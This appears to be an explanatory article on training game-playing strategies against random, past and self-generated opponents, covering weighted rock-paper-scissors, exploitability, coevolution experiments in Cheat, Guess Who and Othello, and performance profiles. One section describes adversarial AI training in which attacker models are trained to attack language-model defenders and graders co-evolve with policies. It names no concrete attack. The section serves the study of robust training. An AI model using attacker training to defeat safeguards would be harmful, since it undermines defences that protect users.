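# Training against random, past and self-generated opponents: what coevolution research on zero-sum games says about instability in adversarial AI training

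## Training a player when the only yardstick is another player

Competitive coevolution and self-play train a player, usually a computer program, by making it compete against opponents that come out of the same training process. Researchers use them when no outside score exists. A program that labels photographs can be scored by checking its labels against ones people have supplied. A strategy for Othello or poker can only be scored by its results against opponents, and a complete measurement would require playing it against every possible opponent. *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling* (Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues, 2013) points out that this would take a huge or even infinite number of games. Whoever sets up the training therefore has to choose some opponents to represent the rest, and that choice largely determines what the player learns.

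The easiest choice is an opponent that never changes. Cauwet and Teytaud (2018), in *Surprising strategies obtained by stochastic optimization in partially observable games*, used a fixed, highly randomized player, which they called the naive opponent, as the baseline for the simplest of five tuning procedures. The alternative is a self-generated opponent, which the training process itself produces. In self-play, the player meets copies or past versions of itself. In competitive coevolution, the opponents belong to a population that is also evolving. Lehre (2022), in *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation*, describes a common form with two populations, in which an individual gets to reproduce if it does well against members of the opposite population. In cooperative coevolution, by contrast, the populations evolve parts of one design, such as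 a robot's body and its controller, and a part scores well when the whole robot does. Competitive coevolution is meant to produce an arms race, in which each side's improvement forces the other to improve. Lehre lists successes, including the design of sorting networks and the patching of software bugs, but warns that the algorithms are poorly understood and that pathological behaviour often limits their use.

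### A game small enough to solve by hand

Much of the difficulty already appears in rock-paper-scissors with slightly uneven stakes. Suppose that rock beating scissors is worth 2 points and the other two wins are worth 1 each. The loser loses whatever the winner gains, so the game is zero-sum. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
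|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −2 | +1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, "always play rock" is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy picks among pure strategies with set probabilities, for instance each move a third of the time. The best response to an opponent is whatever earns the most against that opponent: paper against rock, scissors against paper, rock against scissors. These best responses form a cycle, so the game is non-transitive: scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, but scissors does not beat rock. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) classes a game as non-transitive if it contains even one such trio of strategies. If there is no such trio, one can rank the strategies from worst to best, which makes the problem much easier.

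A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In this game, each player's equilibrium strategy is a mixture against which all three of the opponent's moves earn the same. If a player chooses rock with probability *r*, paper with probability *p* and scissors with probability *s*, the opponent earns 2*s* − *p* by playing rock, *r* − *s* by playing paper and *p* − 2*r* by playing scissors. Both players have the same moves and payoffs, so the value of the game, meaning what each can secure with best play, is zero. Setting the three expressions to zero gives *r* = *s* and *p* = 2*r*, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the equilibrium mixture is 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/4 scissors. Paper gets the largest share because it beats rock, the move with the largest possible win. According to *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012), rock-paper-scissors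 games with general payoffs have exactly one equilibrium, and it uses all three moves.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that safety. It is the amount by which the strategy's score falls below the value of the game against the opponent that does best against it. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, since paper wins a point every time. Always playing scissors has an exploitability of 2, and the equilibrium mixture has an exploitability of 0.

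In larger games, nobody can search all possible opponents, so researchers estimate a player's exploitability by looking for an opponent that does well against it. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) reports two such searches for a bot that plays the seven-player board game Diplomacy. In the first, a learning program trained specifically to beat the bot, and in the second, expert humans played repeatedly against copies of it in all six other seats. Such estimates are only lower bounds, because someone may later find a stronger opponent.

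### What counts as better

Jaśkowski and colleagues argue that "the best strategy" is a vague goal for training, because it could mean the strategy with the best expected result or the one with the smallest possible loss. A solution concept removes this vagueness by defining which candidates count as solutions. Popovici (2017), in *Bridging Supervised Learning and Test-Based Co-optimization*, gives an example from outside games. An engineer has to place a few expensive automatic valves in a network of water pipes so that water keeps flowing after a break. The engineer can aim for the best average result over the many possible breaks or for the best result in the worst of them. A layout that copes well with nearly every break but fails completely in one would score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

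The weighted game has the same split. Here are five strategies, measured both ways.

| Strategy | Average against a uniformly random opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | +1/3 | 1 |
| Always paper | 0 | 1 |
| Always scissors | −1/3 | 2 |
| Each move 1/3 of the time | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper, 1/4 scissors | 0 | 0 |

Rock is the solution if "better" means the best average against random play, but if it means the best worst case, the solution is the equilibrium mixture, which only breaks even on average against the random player. Both definitions are valid, but a developer who hasn't chosen between them can't say whether moving from rock to the mixture is progress. Against a fixed opponent, a mixed strategy earns the weighted average of what its pure strategies earn, so it can never earn more than the best of them. Training against a fixed opponent can therefore always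 end in a pure strategy, and in rock-paper-scissors every pure strategy has an opponent that beats it every time.

Coevolution researchers also use other solution concepts. *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution* (Yo and de Jong, 2019) lists the Pareto-optimal set alongside expected utility (the average result) and Nash equilibrium. The Pareto approach discards a strategy only if another strategy does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. This is not much help in rock-paper-scissors. A lecture slide titled *Solution as Set of Maximal Candidates* gives the solution as the set of all three moves, and the uneven stakes do not change that.

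*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) argues for expected utility over Nash solutions because Nash solutions need not perform well. The table shows an example, in which rock wins an average of a third of a point per game against an opponent against whom the equilibrium mixture only breaks even. But expected utility depends on the distribution of opponents, which someone has to choose. If the opponent plays rock 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each, paper is the best choice, with an average of +0.4. If the opponent plays paper 60% of the time instead, scissors is the best choice. Each of the three moves is best on average against some distribution. Jaśkowski and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot decide between good average play and strength against strong opponents without assuming how often each kind of opponent occurs in the real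 world, which is generally hard to know.

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) shows how far a player's average result can differ from its worst case. The study used 43 hand-written bots from programming competitions, which played matches of 1,000 rounds with each win worth 1 point. Uniformly random play, the equilibrium of this version, earned an average of 0 per match. The strongest bot, Greenberg, averaged about 288 and lost by less than 4 to its worst opponent in the collection. Always playing rock lost about 610 points per match on average and all 1,000 to its worst opponent. Safe play therefore missed many points that a bot good at predicting its opponents could win. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that neither measure is enough by itself, which seems right for a mixed field of opponents. But the worst case deserves more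 weight when opponents can study the player and adapt, because once one of them finds a weakness, the average no longer reflects the play it will face.

The choice of solution concept also affects comparisons between training methods. Yo and de Jong want it made before anyone designs the coevolutionary set-up. According to Jaśkowski and colleagues, ordinary coevolution, in which individuals score by beating one another, does not aim at any known solution concept, so judging methods by average results favors a method that trains on average results. In their Othello experiment, evolution against random opponents tied for first among five methods by average result but came fourth when the finished players played each other.

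### What each opponent teaches in the weighted game

The first opponent, the naive one, picks each move at random with probability 1/3. Against it, rock averages +1/3, paper 0 and scissors −1/3, so training settles on rock. The trained player then loses a point in every game against anyone who plays paper. The training record doesn't show this weakness, because the score against the random opponent is the highest available and stays there.

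Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game, in which each strategy has a rating and the payoff is the difference between two ratings, and a cyclic game, in which each strategy's wins and losses cancel out across all opponents. In the weighted game, the ratings are the averages just given: 1/3 for rock, 0 for paper and −1/3 for scissors. Subtracting the rating differences from the payoff table leaves an ordinary rock-paper-scissors game in which every win is worth 4/3 points. For example, rock's 2 points against scissors are a rating difference of 2/3 plus 4/3, and paper's 1 point against rock is −1/3 plus 4/3. Against a uniformly random opponent, the cyclic part averages to zero for every strategy, so training responds only to the ratings, even though the cyclic part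 is larger.

In iterated best response, each new strategy is the best response to the previous one. *InnateCoder* (2025) describes this procedure as perhaps the simplest self-play algorithm. Starting from rock, it produces paper, then scissors, then rock again, and the cycle repeats without end. Each strategy beats its predecessor, by 1 point, 1 point and 2 points, so a developer who watched only those results would see an unbroken run of wins. But the average score against random play goes from +1/3 to 0 to −1/3 and back to +1/3, and exploitability never drops below 1. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this kind of self-play assumes that a player that beats its latest predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. That holds in a transitive game but fails here at the second step, when scissors beats paper but would lose to rock. A procedure that also trains against earlier opponents can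 escape the cycle, under the conditions given in the convergence theorems.

The naive opponent, which plays uniformly at random, is even less useful for training in the ordinary game, where every win pays 1. That game's transitive part is zero, so rock, paper, scissors and every mixture of them average exactly 0 against random play, and training gets no signal. A training run would still show small differences between strategies, but only by luck, because it plays a finite number of games. The signal disappears because uniformly random play is the equilibrium strategy in this game, and an equilibrium strategy that uses every move gives the other player no reason to prefer one of them. A perfectly safe opponent can therefore be as useless for training as a very bad one. The weighted game's equilibrium strategy, the mixture of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, gives no signal either.

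### Attackers, graders and game opponents in AI training

Developers of AI systems now face the same choice of opponents, because the attackers, graders and rivals that their models train against are often models under training themselves. Self-play produced AlphaZero's superhuman chess and Go, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also notes its use for language models. The older way to defend a language model against attacks was to train it on a stored collection of malicious inputs, which leaves it open to an adversary who adapts. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) instead trained an attacker model at OpenAI against a population of defender models that were learning at the same time, and used the attacker in training GPT-5.6. Researchers also train graders alongside the models they grade. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), one model writes grading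 criteria while another writes answers, and each updates against the other's most recent behaviour. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) also updates the two in turn, but freezes the model that checks answers against the criteria. How much of the zero-sum theory applies depends first on the rewards. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) couples attacker and defender through a shared score with opposite signs, whereas *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out that such a game is zero-sum only if the two rewards are exact opposites. In GPT-Red they typically are not, because a defender has to resist the attack and also finish the user's task. If the attack fails but the defender also fails the task, both sides lose.

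## Five ways to tune a strategy, compared on 12 games

In rock-paper-scissors, a program can find the best response to an opponent by checking three moves. Most games have far too many strategies to check, so it has to search by trial and error. Cauwet and Teytaud compared five procedures for doing this on 12 two-player zero-sum games. Four of the five change a strategy in the same way and differ only in which opponents the changed strategy must face before it replaces the old one. The study is therefore a fairly direct comparison of random and self-generated opponents.

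Most of the games hide something from the players, such as the opponent's cards or moves. Equilibria of such games are usually impractical to find. Even approximating one takes heavy computation, and for games of unlimited length the exact problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve it in every case. Cauwet and Teytaud therefore wrote playing programs with adjustable numbers and searched for good values. The program for the dice game Pig had one such number, and the program for the card game Flip had 420. In the card game War, three numbers determine how often a player returns won cards to the deck in ascending, descending or random order. The naive opponent is typically the same program with its numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution.

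### Changing a strategy and testing the change

The search produces a candidate by adding a random amount to each number in the current strategy. The typical size of these amounts, called the step size, starts at 1. If the candidate passes its test, it becomes the current strategy and the step size doubles. Otherwise, the search keeps the current strategy and multiplies the step size by 0.84.

These factors follow an old rule called the one-fifth success rule. *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018) gives the general form: multiply the step size by a number *F* after a success and divide it by the fourth root of *F* after a failure. With *F* = 2, the failure factor is about 0.84, so four failures cancel one success and the step size holds steady when a fifth of the candidates succeed. Twenty failures in a row reduce the step size to about 3% of what it was.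 Frequent success suggests that the search can take longer steps, and frequent failure suggests that new candidates should be closer to the current strategy. The rule makes sense when success means getting closer to a fixed goal, but when the opponents change, success only means having beaten a particular opponent, and the step size still grows.

A Bernstein race has two players meet until one has a statistically significant lead, and corrects for the repeated testing so that the risk of ever choosing the weaker player stays below a chosen limit. Without that correction, every extra test adds a chance of error, so 20 tests that each have a small risk δ of going wrong have a combined risk of about 20δ. A fixed match of 101 games needs no repeated testing, but if the players are almost equally strong, keeping whichever wins at least 51 games picks the weaker one nearly half the time.

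The method comes from Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert (2008), in *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*. Suppose that a player has an average result of X̄ after *t* games. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true average μ satisfies

|X̄ − μ| ≤ σ√(2 ln(3/δ) / *t*) + 3*R* ln(3/δ) / *t*,

where σ is the standard deviation of the results so far and *R* is the gap between the best and worst possible result. A contestant drops out of the race once the top of its interval falls below the bottom of another's. Because σ appears in the formula, results that vary little settle a race sooner. Mnih and colleagues found the smallest saving on a task with yes-or-no outcomes, which vary as much as bounded results can, and wins and losses are outcomes of this kind.

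Such a race between two equally strong players would probably never end. Cauwet and Teytaud therefore stopped it once they knew the winning rate to within 0.01 and declared the current leader the winner. By the formula above, with a 5% risk of error on a single check, reaching that precision takes about 23,000 games between evenly matched players. With this cut-off, a candidate that is only as good as the current strategy can replace it by luck.

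### Who the candidate has to beat

Naive tuning has the candidate and the current strategy each play the naive opponent instead of each other, and keeps the one that does better.

Iterative tuning plays each candidate against the current strategy and replaces that strategy if the candidate wins more than half the games. This resembles iterated best response, but it accepts any improvement instead of requiring the best response. The advantage is that the opponent gets stronger as the strategy does, so the results should stay informative. Cauwet and Teytaud also warn of a "red queen effect", in which strategies keep beating the previous generation but become so specialized that they lose to simple players.

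Two further procedures keep every strategy they have ever accepted, so their population is really an archive. In what the study calls real coevolution, a candidate has to beat every member of this population in a separate race. If the population has ten members, the candidate has to win ten races to be accepted. Approximate coevolution takes less computation because the candidate only has to beat one member, drawn at random. Both versions need only one population because each strategy has one part for moving first and another for moving second.

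The seed method generates many random players for each side, plays every pair and keeps the players with the best average results, without mutating any of them. *Learning opening books in partially observable games* (Cazenave, Liu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to a program that makes random choices while playing. Those choices depend on a starting number, the random seed. Fixing the seed makes the program deterministic, so each pair needs only one game. With 380 seeds per side, that is still 144,400 games.

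Cauwet and Teytaud describe the seed method as an extreme form of coevolution. *Automatically Reinforcing a Game AI* (St-Pierre, Hoock and colleagues, 2016) describes it more usefully, with the chosen seed as the best response to an opponent that picks its seeds at random. The seed method therefore uses the same kind of opponent as naive tuning, but it searches by sampling widely instead of improving one strategy step by step.

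### The weighted game again

The effect of each acceptance rule is easy to see in weighted rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the search starts from rock, considers only pure strategies, tries each of the three moves equally often, always judges a match correctly and counts a tie as a failure.

Naive tuning stays at rock, and iterative tuning repeats the same endless cycle as iterated best response. The step-size rule would double the step at each new strategy in the cycle, just as it would if the strategy were improving.

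Starting from rock, real coevolution accepts paper, because paper beats the population's only member. The population is now rock and paper, and no move beats both, because scissors loses to rock, rock loses to paper, and a second paper only ties with the first. The search therefore stops at paper, which loses a point per game to scissors. The other starting moves also lead to a stop after one acceptance, at scissors when the search starts from paper and at rock when it starts from scissors.

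Mixed strategies would let it progress again. A player that chooses paper 80% of the time and scissors 20% of the time earns 0.4 points per game against rock and 0.2 against paper, so it could join. But the equilibrium mixture, which is the safest strategy, breaks even against every opponent, so a rule that requires a win over every member can never admit it unless a race mistakes a tie for a win.

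Approximate coevolution doesn't freeze, because every move loses to some other move. Paper joins the population when the randomly drawn member is rock, scissors joins when it is paper, and rock joins when it is scissors. Whenever one move becomes common, the move that beats it gets more chances to join, so in the long run the shares even out at a third each. These aren't the equilibrium shares, because acceptance depends only on who wins, not on how many points the win is worth. A player that drew a random member of this population for each game would have an exploitability of 1/3. Drawing at random also helps in the frozen population of rock and paper, where playing each half the time has an exploitability of 1/2, compared with 1 for paper alone. Cauwet and Teytaud mention this way of using a population, but their algorithms discard the population and return only the last accepted strategy,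 which in this game is a single move with an exploitability of 1 or 2.

### Scores against the default player

Each procedure ran once per game, for 24 hours. The standard deviations in the results reflect luck in the test games but not luck in the training, so a second run might have put the procedures in a different order. The results also depend on the hand-written programs, because a procedure can only find strategies that some setting of a program's adjustable numbers produces. Cauwet and Teytaud included Nim, four-in-a-row and Pig, where nothing is hidden from the players, only to see how general the methods were. They did not expect meaningful results from those games.

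The table gives winning rates, in percent, against the default player for eight of the games. A dash means the procedure did not complete an iteration.

| Game | Naive | Iterative | Approximate coevolution | Real coevolution | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batawaf | 62.8 | 62.7 | 62.7 | 44.4 | 62.7 |
| War | 63.2 | 65.3 | 51.7 | 48.7 | 63.2 |
| Flip | 59.3 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 59.1 | 55.4 |
| Cheat | 80.3 | 81.7 | 78.3 | 81.1 | 84.5 |
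| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 44.5 | 59.5 | 44.5 | 69.6 | 75.0 |
| Phantom four-in-a-row | – | 65.7 | 54.9 | 59.8 | 69.0 |
| Nim | – | 58.9 | 50.0 | 66.9 | 74.0 |
| Four-in-a-row | 75.0 | 100.0 | – | 44.2 | 63.0 |

Naive tuning came first in only 3 of the 16 versions of the games, even though it optimizes exactly this score. Iterative tuning and the seed method came first in five each, approximate coevolution in two, and one version ended in a tie between iterative tuning and approximate coevolution. Cauwet and Teytaud suggest that a fixed opponent stops being informative once a strategy beats it nearly every time. For example, two candidates that win 99% and 99.5% of their games are too close for a race that stops at a precision of 0.01 to tell apart. That is a real problem, but it can't be the whole explanation, because most of the scores here are between 50% and 85%.

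In Batawaf, a relative of War with a different deck, the choice of opponent hardly mattered. Players decide only how to order the cards they win when putting them at the bottom of their deck. Placing the best card first won 68.8% of games against random ordering and 57.5% against the reverse order. Four of the five procedures reached almost the same score, but real coevolution failed, with 44.4%. This is odd, because its rule accepts only strategies that beat every member of the population, including the starting one. Either the starting strategy differed from the default player in the test, or some races gave the wrong result.

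A few of the scores are based on very few games. In one version of Guess Who, approximate coevolution has a winning rate of 78.6% with a standard deviation of 11.4 points, which matches 11 wins in 14 games. In the other version, naive tuning has a winning rate of 100%. A weak player can always win Guess Who by a lucky guess, so a true rate of 100% is hardly possible, and this score must also come from a small number of games.

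### Results head to head

The four procedures other than the seed method also played each other, in 15 versions of 11 games. Cauwet and Teytaud called a procedure the best if its strategy won at least half its games against each of the other three. Thirteen versions had a best procedure: approximate coevolution in five, real coevolution in three, iterative tuning in three and naive tuning in two. The statement that coevolution dominated in 8 of 13 comparisons is based on the total for its two forms.

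Coevolution's eight wins are less impressive than they sound, because two of the four competing strategies were coevolved. Even if all four were equally good, coevolution would be expected to win about half the time. Some of the wins are also too narrow to be strong evidence. In four-in-a-row, approximate coevolution won 50.6% of its games against both naive and iterative tuning, with a standard deviation of 6 points. A coevolved strategy beat all three others by more than two standard deviations in only three game versions: Flip, the finger-guessing game Morra and the version of Guess Who with randomized play.

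Performance also varied greatly between games. Real coevolution won all three of its match-ups in Flip but only about 30% of its games against each rival in Batawaf. Approximate coevolution won 98.3% against naive tuning in Cheat and lost every game to it in phantom four-in-a-row. Small changes to the program also mattered. Iterative tuning won 72.4% against naive tuning in the randomized version of Guess Who, but only 20% in the deterministic version, which has one fewer parameter. Given this variation, Cauwet and Teytaud don't claim that any procedure is clearly superior, and they suggest trying several.

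Naive tuning uses a random opponent, while iterative tuning uses the latest version of the strategy itself. When the two resulting strategies played each other, the iterative one was ahead in 11 of the 15 game versions, behind in two and level in two. Several of its leads were within the margin of error, but it was clearly ahead in Cheat, randomized Guess Who, Morra, Flip, War and one version of Batawaf. The naive strategy was clearly ahead in deterministic Guess Who and phantom tic-tac-toe. This is modest evidence in favor of self-generated opponents, but it measures strength against only one other trained player and provides little evidence about the worst case.

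### Loops that close through ties

Cauwet and Teytaud conclude that superiority in these games is not transitive, which would rule out a single ranking of players. The most striking numbers come from Cheat, a card game in which players put cards face down and may lie about their color. The iterative strategy beat the naive one in 97.3% of games, and the naive one beat real coevolution in 97.7%. The Elo model, used for chess ratings, predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Under this model, the iterative strategy should have beaten real coevolution in more than 99.9% of games, but it won 50.2%.

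Draws probably account for part of this. Cauwet and Teytaud watched the tuned players and worked out a way never to lose at Cheat. When the opponent has two or three cards, the player who chooses the color names one that the opponent doesn't hold and calls "cheat" on the next card. If the color is already set and the opponent has three cards, the player calls "cheat" at once. The opponent then never gets below two cards. Two players using this method would always draw and score 50% each, whatever their records against weaker players.

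Nim and the two phantom games, in which players can't see where the opponent has moved, show the same pattern in a simpler form. All the strategies in these three games are deterministic, so two players can only produce two different games, one with each of them moving first. In Nim, real coevolution won both games against approximate coevolution, which won both against naive tuning, but naive tuning tied with real coevolution. In phantom tic-tac-toe, real coevolution won both games against approximate coevolution, which won both against iterative tuning, but iterative tuning tied with real coevolution. In phantom four-in-a-row, naive tuning beat real coevolution, which beat iterative tuning, but iterative tuning tied with naive tuning. The naive strategy for phantom four-in-a-row may never have changed from its random start, since the table of scores against the default player has no entry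 for it.

These results are intransitive, but none of the trios is a rock-paper-scissors loop, in which every match-up has a winner. Such loops occur only in Batawaf, War and Pig, and each includes at least one win smaller than its standard deviation.

The distinction matters for training because iterative tuning moves on only after a win. A loop that contains a tie therefore shouldn't make it cycle, except when the limited race counts the tie as a win for whichever player happens to be ahead. Cauwet and Teytaud warn that cycles make naive and iterative tuning risky, and the weighted game shows how that could happen. But their tournament shows only that no single rating fits the players. With four strategies per game, it could easily have missed any strict loops.

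### When random sampling is enough

The success of the seed method surprised Cauwet and Teytaud most. It scored highest against the default player in Cheat, Nim and both phantom games. Battleship was so slow to simulate that there was time for just 54 games, so only the seed method found anything useful, with a winning rate of 77%. In Nim, where the program had 383 separate numbers to set, the other procedures struggled to improve a strategy step by step. The seed method was seldom far behind the best procedure, with four-in-a-row the main exception.

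But it didn't take part in the head-to-head matches, so its reputation for robustness is based on average results against a random opponent. Cazenave and colleagues tested what happens against an opponent that adapts, using Phantom Go (Go in which players can't see each other's stones) on a 5×5 board. The best seed won 70.7% of games against the original program. They then let the opponent try several random seeds and keep the one that worked best. The winning rate fell to 49.8% when the opponent had two seeds to choose from, 23.4% with four and 0.2% with 16. St-Pierre and colleagues report the same weakness against opponents who play repeatedly and learn.

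The remedy in both studies is to compute a Nash equilibrium of the same table of games and draw a seed at random with the equilibrium probabilities, instead of picking the seed with the best average. In the Phantom Go test, this mixture won 63.8% of games against the original program, about 7 points less than the best seed, but still won 41.3% when the opponent could choose among 16 seeds. The random players were therefore good enough to build a fairly safe strategy from, and the weakness came from choosing one of them by its average.

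A later study suggests that the seed method also has limited room for improvement. In *Parallel Noisy Optimization in Front of Simulators*, Oquab, Rapin and colleagues tested a variant with a budget of 300 matches for most of the games. It raised a strong Phantom Go program's winning rate against its original version to 70%, but in eight games without hidden information the rates were between 49% and 53%. The gains usually came within a few hundred matches and then levelled off, even with tens of thousands more. So the seed method is a good choice when matches take a lot of computing time or the parameters are hard to improve gradually, but less so when there is plenty of computing time.

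### Guess Who: beating the last version and getting worse

Guess Who is the only game in the study for which Cauwet and Teytaud compared tuned strategies with a known optimum. Each player secretly draws a number from 1 to 128. The players take turns asking whether the other's number is among the first *x* of those still possible, and whoever identifies the other's number first wins. In *Optimal Strategy in "Guess Who?"*, Nica (2015) proved that halving the possibilities with every question, the usual advice, is wrong for a player who has fallen behind.

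Suppose a player has 8 possibilities left and the opponent has 2. The opponent will finish on the next turn, so halving to 4 is certain to lose, while asking about a single number wins one time in eight. Halving minimizes the expected number of questions, but finishing before the opponent can require a gamble.

Nica's rule depends on how many possibilities the player has left, *n*, and how many the opponent has left, *m*. It uses the largest power of two below *m*. If *n* is more than twice that power, the player is behind and should ask about exactly that many numbers. Otherwise, the player should halve the possibilities. With 20 possibilities against 6, for example, the power is 4, so the player should ask about 4 numbers. According to Nica's formulas, this wins 21.7% of the time with best play afterwards, compared with 20% for halving.

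Cauwet and Teytaud tuned their strategies in three stages of four hours each. In the first stage, they optimized a simple formula against a player who always halves. The resulting strategy halves when level or ahead, and otherwise asks about half as many numbers as the opponent has left. In the second stage, they tuned a more flexible formula against this strategy, and in the third, a still more flexible one against the winner of the second. The first stage is naive tuning with a competent fixed opponent in place of a random one, and the other two are steps of iterative tuning.

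Each new strategy beat the one before it, but only the first-stage strategy scored about 50% against Nica's exact solution. Its two successors had become better at beating particular opponents but did worse against optimal play.

Comparing the two rules explains the good result of the first stage. An opponent who starts at 128 and always halves will have 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and then 2 possibilities left. These are all powers of two, and whenever *m* is a power of two, half of *m* is the number that Nica's rule prescribes for a player who is behind. The tuned strategy therefore makes the optimal choice in every position that can arise against a halving opponent. It errs when *m* is some other number. With 20 possibilities against 6, it asks about 3 numbers instead of 4 and does no better than halving. Such positions never came up in its training, but a strategy tuned against it could exploit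 them.

This also limits what we can conclude from the example about random opponents. The fixed opponent in the first stage was already a good player, and it happened to lead the search into positions where a very simple formula is exactly right. A highly randomized opponent might have produced a quite different result.

The comparison with the exact solution also has limits, because a strategy can draw with an optimal player and still be exploitable. In the weighted rock-paper-scissors game, every strategy breaks even against the equilibrium mixture. In Guess Who, the first strategy won about half its games against the optimum but lost to its successor. A losing record against the optimum is more informative. When the players take turns going first, an unexploitable strategy wins at least half its games against anyone, so the amount by which the two later strategies fell short of half is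 a lower bound on how exploitable they are. Cauwet and Teytaud ran their experiments before Nica's solution appeared, when the only visible trend was that each version beat the last.

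## When a random opponent is enough

In Guess Who, the strategy tuned against a fixed opponent did best against optimal play. Researchers have compared fixed and changing opponents more systematically in Othello, keeping the search procedure the same and varying only the opponents.

In most of these experiments, a random opponent is a complete strategy with randomly drawn settings, like Cauwet and Teytaud's naive opponent. The training program draws new settings every generation.

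### A target that stays in place

Random opponents vary, but they always come from the same distribution. A strategy's average result is therefore a direct estimate of its expected utility, and a developer can compare a score from the tenth generation with one from the two-hundredth. Coevolution doesn't allow this comparison, because when the members of a population all play each other, their average result is 50% in every generation, whether they are getting better or worse.

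Even for tic-tac-toe, calculating expected utility exactly would take games against about 3.47 × 10¹⁶² different strategies, according to Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Performance Profile*. But a sample is enough, and its size depends on how much the results vary, not on how many strategies exist. Chong, Tiňo and colleagues (2012), in *Improving Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, worked out how large the sample has to be. If a strategy meets *N* random opponents and each result counts as 0 or 1, Chebyshev's inequality puts the chance of an error of ε or more at no more than 1/(4*N*ε²). Being 95% sure of an error below one percentage point then takes 50,000 opponents. Chong and colleagues reduced this number by using the fact that averages over many games nearly follow a normal distribution. The requirement becomes

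*N* = *z*²σ² / δ²,

where δ is the error one is willing to accept, σ is the standard deviation of a single result and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Since σ is at most 1/2 here, about 9,600 opponents are always enough.

The drawback is the fading signal that Cauwet and Teytaud suspected in naive tuning. If one player would beat another in 55% of games and the Elo model holds, the stronger player would win 55% of games against an opponent as good as the weaker player, who would win 50%. Each would need to play about 800 games for their win rates to differ by two standard errors. Against an opponent that the weaker player beats 99% of the time, the stronger player would win 99.2%, and each would need about 22,000 games to show the difference as clearly.

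Strong random opponents are also extremely rare. Jaśkowski and colleagues drew 500,000 random Othello strategies, and none scored 80% against other random strategies, which is about what the weakest of their five training methods scored. The true share of random strategies that strong is therefore probably below six in a million. A training run with 50 new random opponents in each of 200 generations uses only 10,000, so it will most likely include none that strong.

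### Five methods and two rankings

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and flip any enemy discs they enclose in a line. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. Both research groups trained a very simple player called a weighted piece counter. It gives each square a weight, adds the weights of the squares it occupies, subtracts those of the squares its opponent occupies, and chooses the move that leads to the highest total. Training therefore has to find 64 weights.

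Chong and colleagues used a population of 50 strategies. In each generation, they kept the best 25 and added 25 slightly altered copies. In ordinary coevolution, a strategy's fitness was its average result against the 50 strategies in the population. In the alternative, it was the average result against *N* random strategies. They evolved players for black and for white separately, with 30 runs each.

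With *N* = 50, when both methods used the same number of games, the black players trained on random opponents won 82.2% of their games against new random opponents, compared with 74.5% for the coevolved ones. For white, the figures were 81.8% and 75.8%. Larger samples raised black's winning rate to 89.9% with 5,000 opponents and 90.6% with 50,000, though the last gain of less than a percentage point took ten times as many games. The coevolved players' performance also varied widely from one generation to the next. Chong and colleagues attribute such swings to populations that specialize in one strategy until another appears that exploits it.

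Because this test favors the method that trains on it, Jaśkowski and colleagues added a tournament between the finished players. They also tested coevolution with two populations, one of players and one of opponents for them. An opponent gained fitness for every pair of players that got different results against it, and gained more if few other opponents separated the same pair. Two hybrid methods replaced half of the coevolved opponents with random ones.

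Each method had 120 runs of 1,000,000 games. The table shows how the final players did, in percent of the available points.

| Method | Opponents per player in each generation | Average against random strategies | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 50 random | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| Two-population hybrid | 25 coevolved, 25 random | 86.4 | 51.3 |
| One-population hybrid | 25 coevolved, 25 random | 83.6 | 54.9 |
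| One population | 50 coevolved | 80.3 | 50.0 |
| Two populations | 50 coevolved | 80.0 | 46.2 |

The first column of results confirms the advantage Chong and colleagues found for random opponents. But in the tournament, random sampling lost to three of the other four methods, including plain one-population coevolution, and its lead over two-population coevolution was too small to count. The one-population hybrid beat every other method and took 56.3% of the points against random sampling.

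### Performance profiles

Nearly all random strategies are mediocre, so a player's average result against them depends almost entirely on how it does against mediocre opponents. To see how each player does against weaker and stronger opponents too, Jaśkowski and colleagues plotted its results by opponent strength. They call this plot a performance profile.

They first had each of the 500,000 random strategies play 1,000 pairs of games against other random strategies. This took a billion games but only had to happen once. They then sorted the strategies into 100 bins by average result and recorded the trained players' average score against each bin. The overall average against random strategies is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the share of random strategies in its bin. A bin with almost no strategies therefore has almost no effect on the average, however badly the player does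 there.

Random sampling did better than the one-population hybrid against weak and average opponents, scoring about 90% against those with a strength of 40%, for example. But its results fell more steeply as the opponents improved, and the hybrid did better against those with a strength above about 68%. The players in the tournament were well above that level, with strengths of around 80% to 87%.

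In 2013 this explanation relied on extrapolation, because the random draw had produced no opponents of tournament strength. For the follow-up study, Jaśkowski and colleagues evolved the missing opponents and filled most of the bins up to a strength of 96%, which took several days on 60 processor cores. Against opponents as strong as the tournament players, the one-population hybrid did best and the two-population hybrid usually came second, as in the tournament. The two methods with the best averages, random sampling and the two-population hybrid, did worst against the strongest opponents. In a new tournament, random sampling came last with 47.4%.

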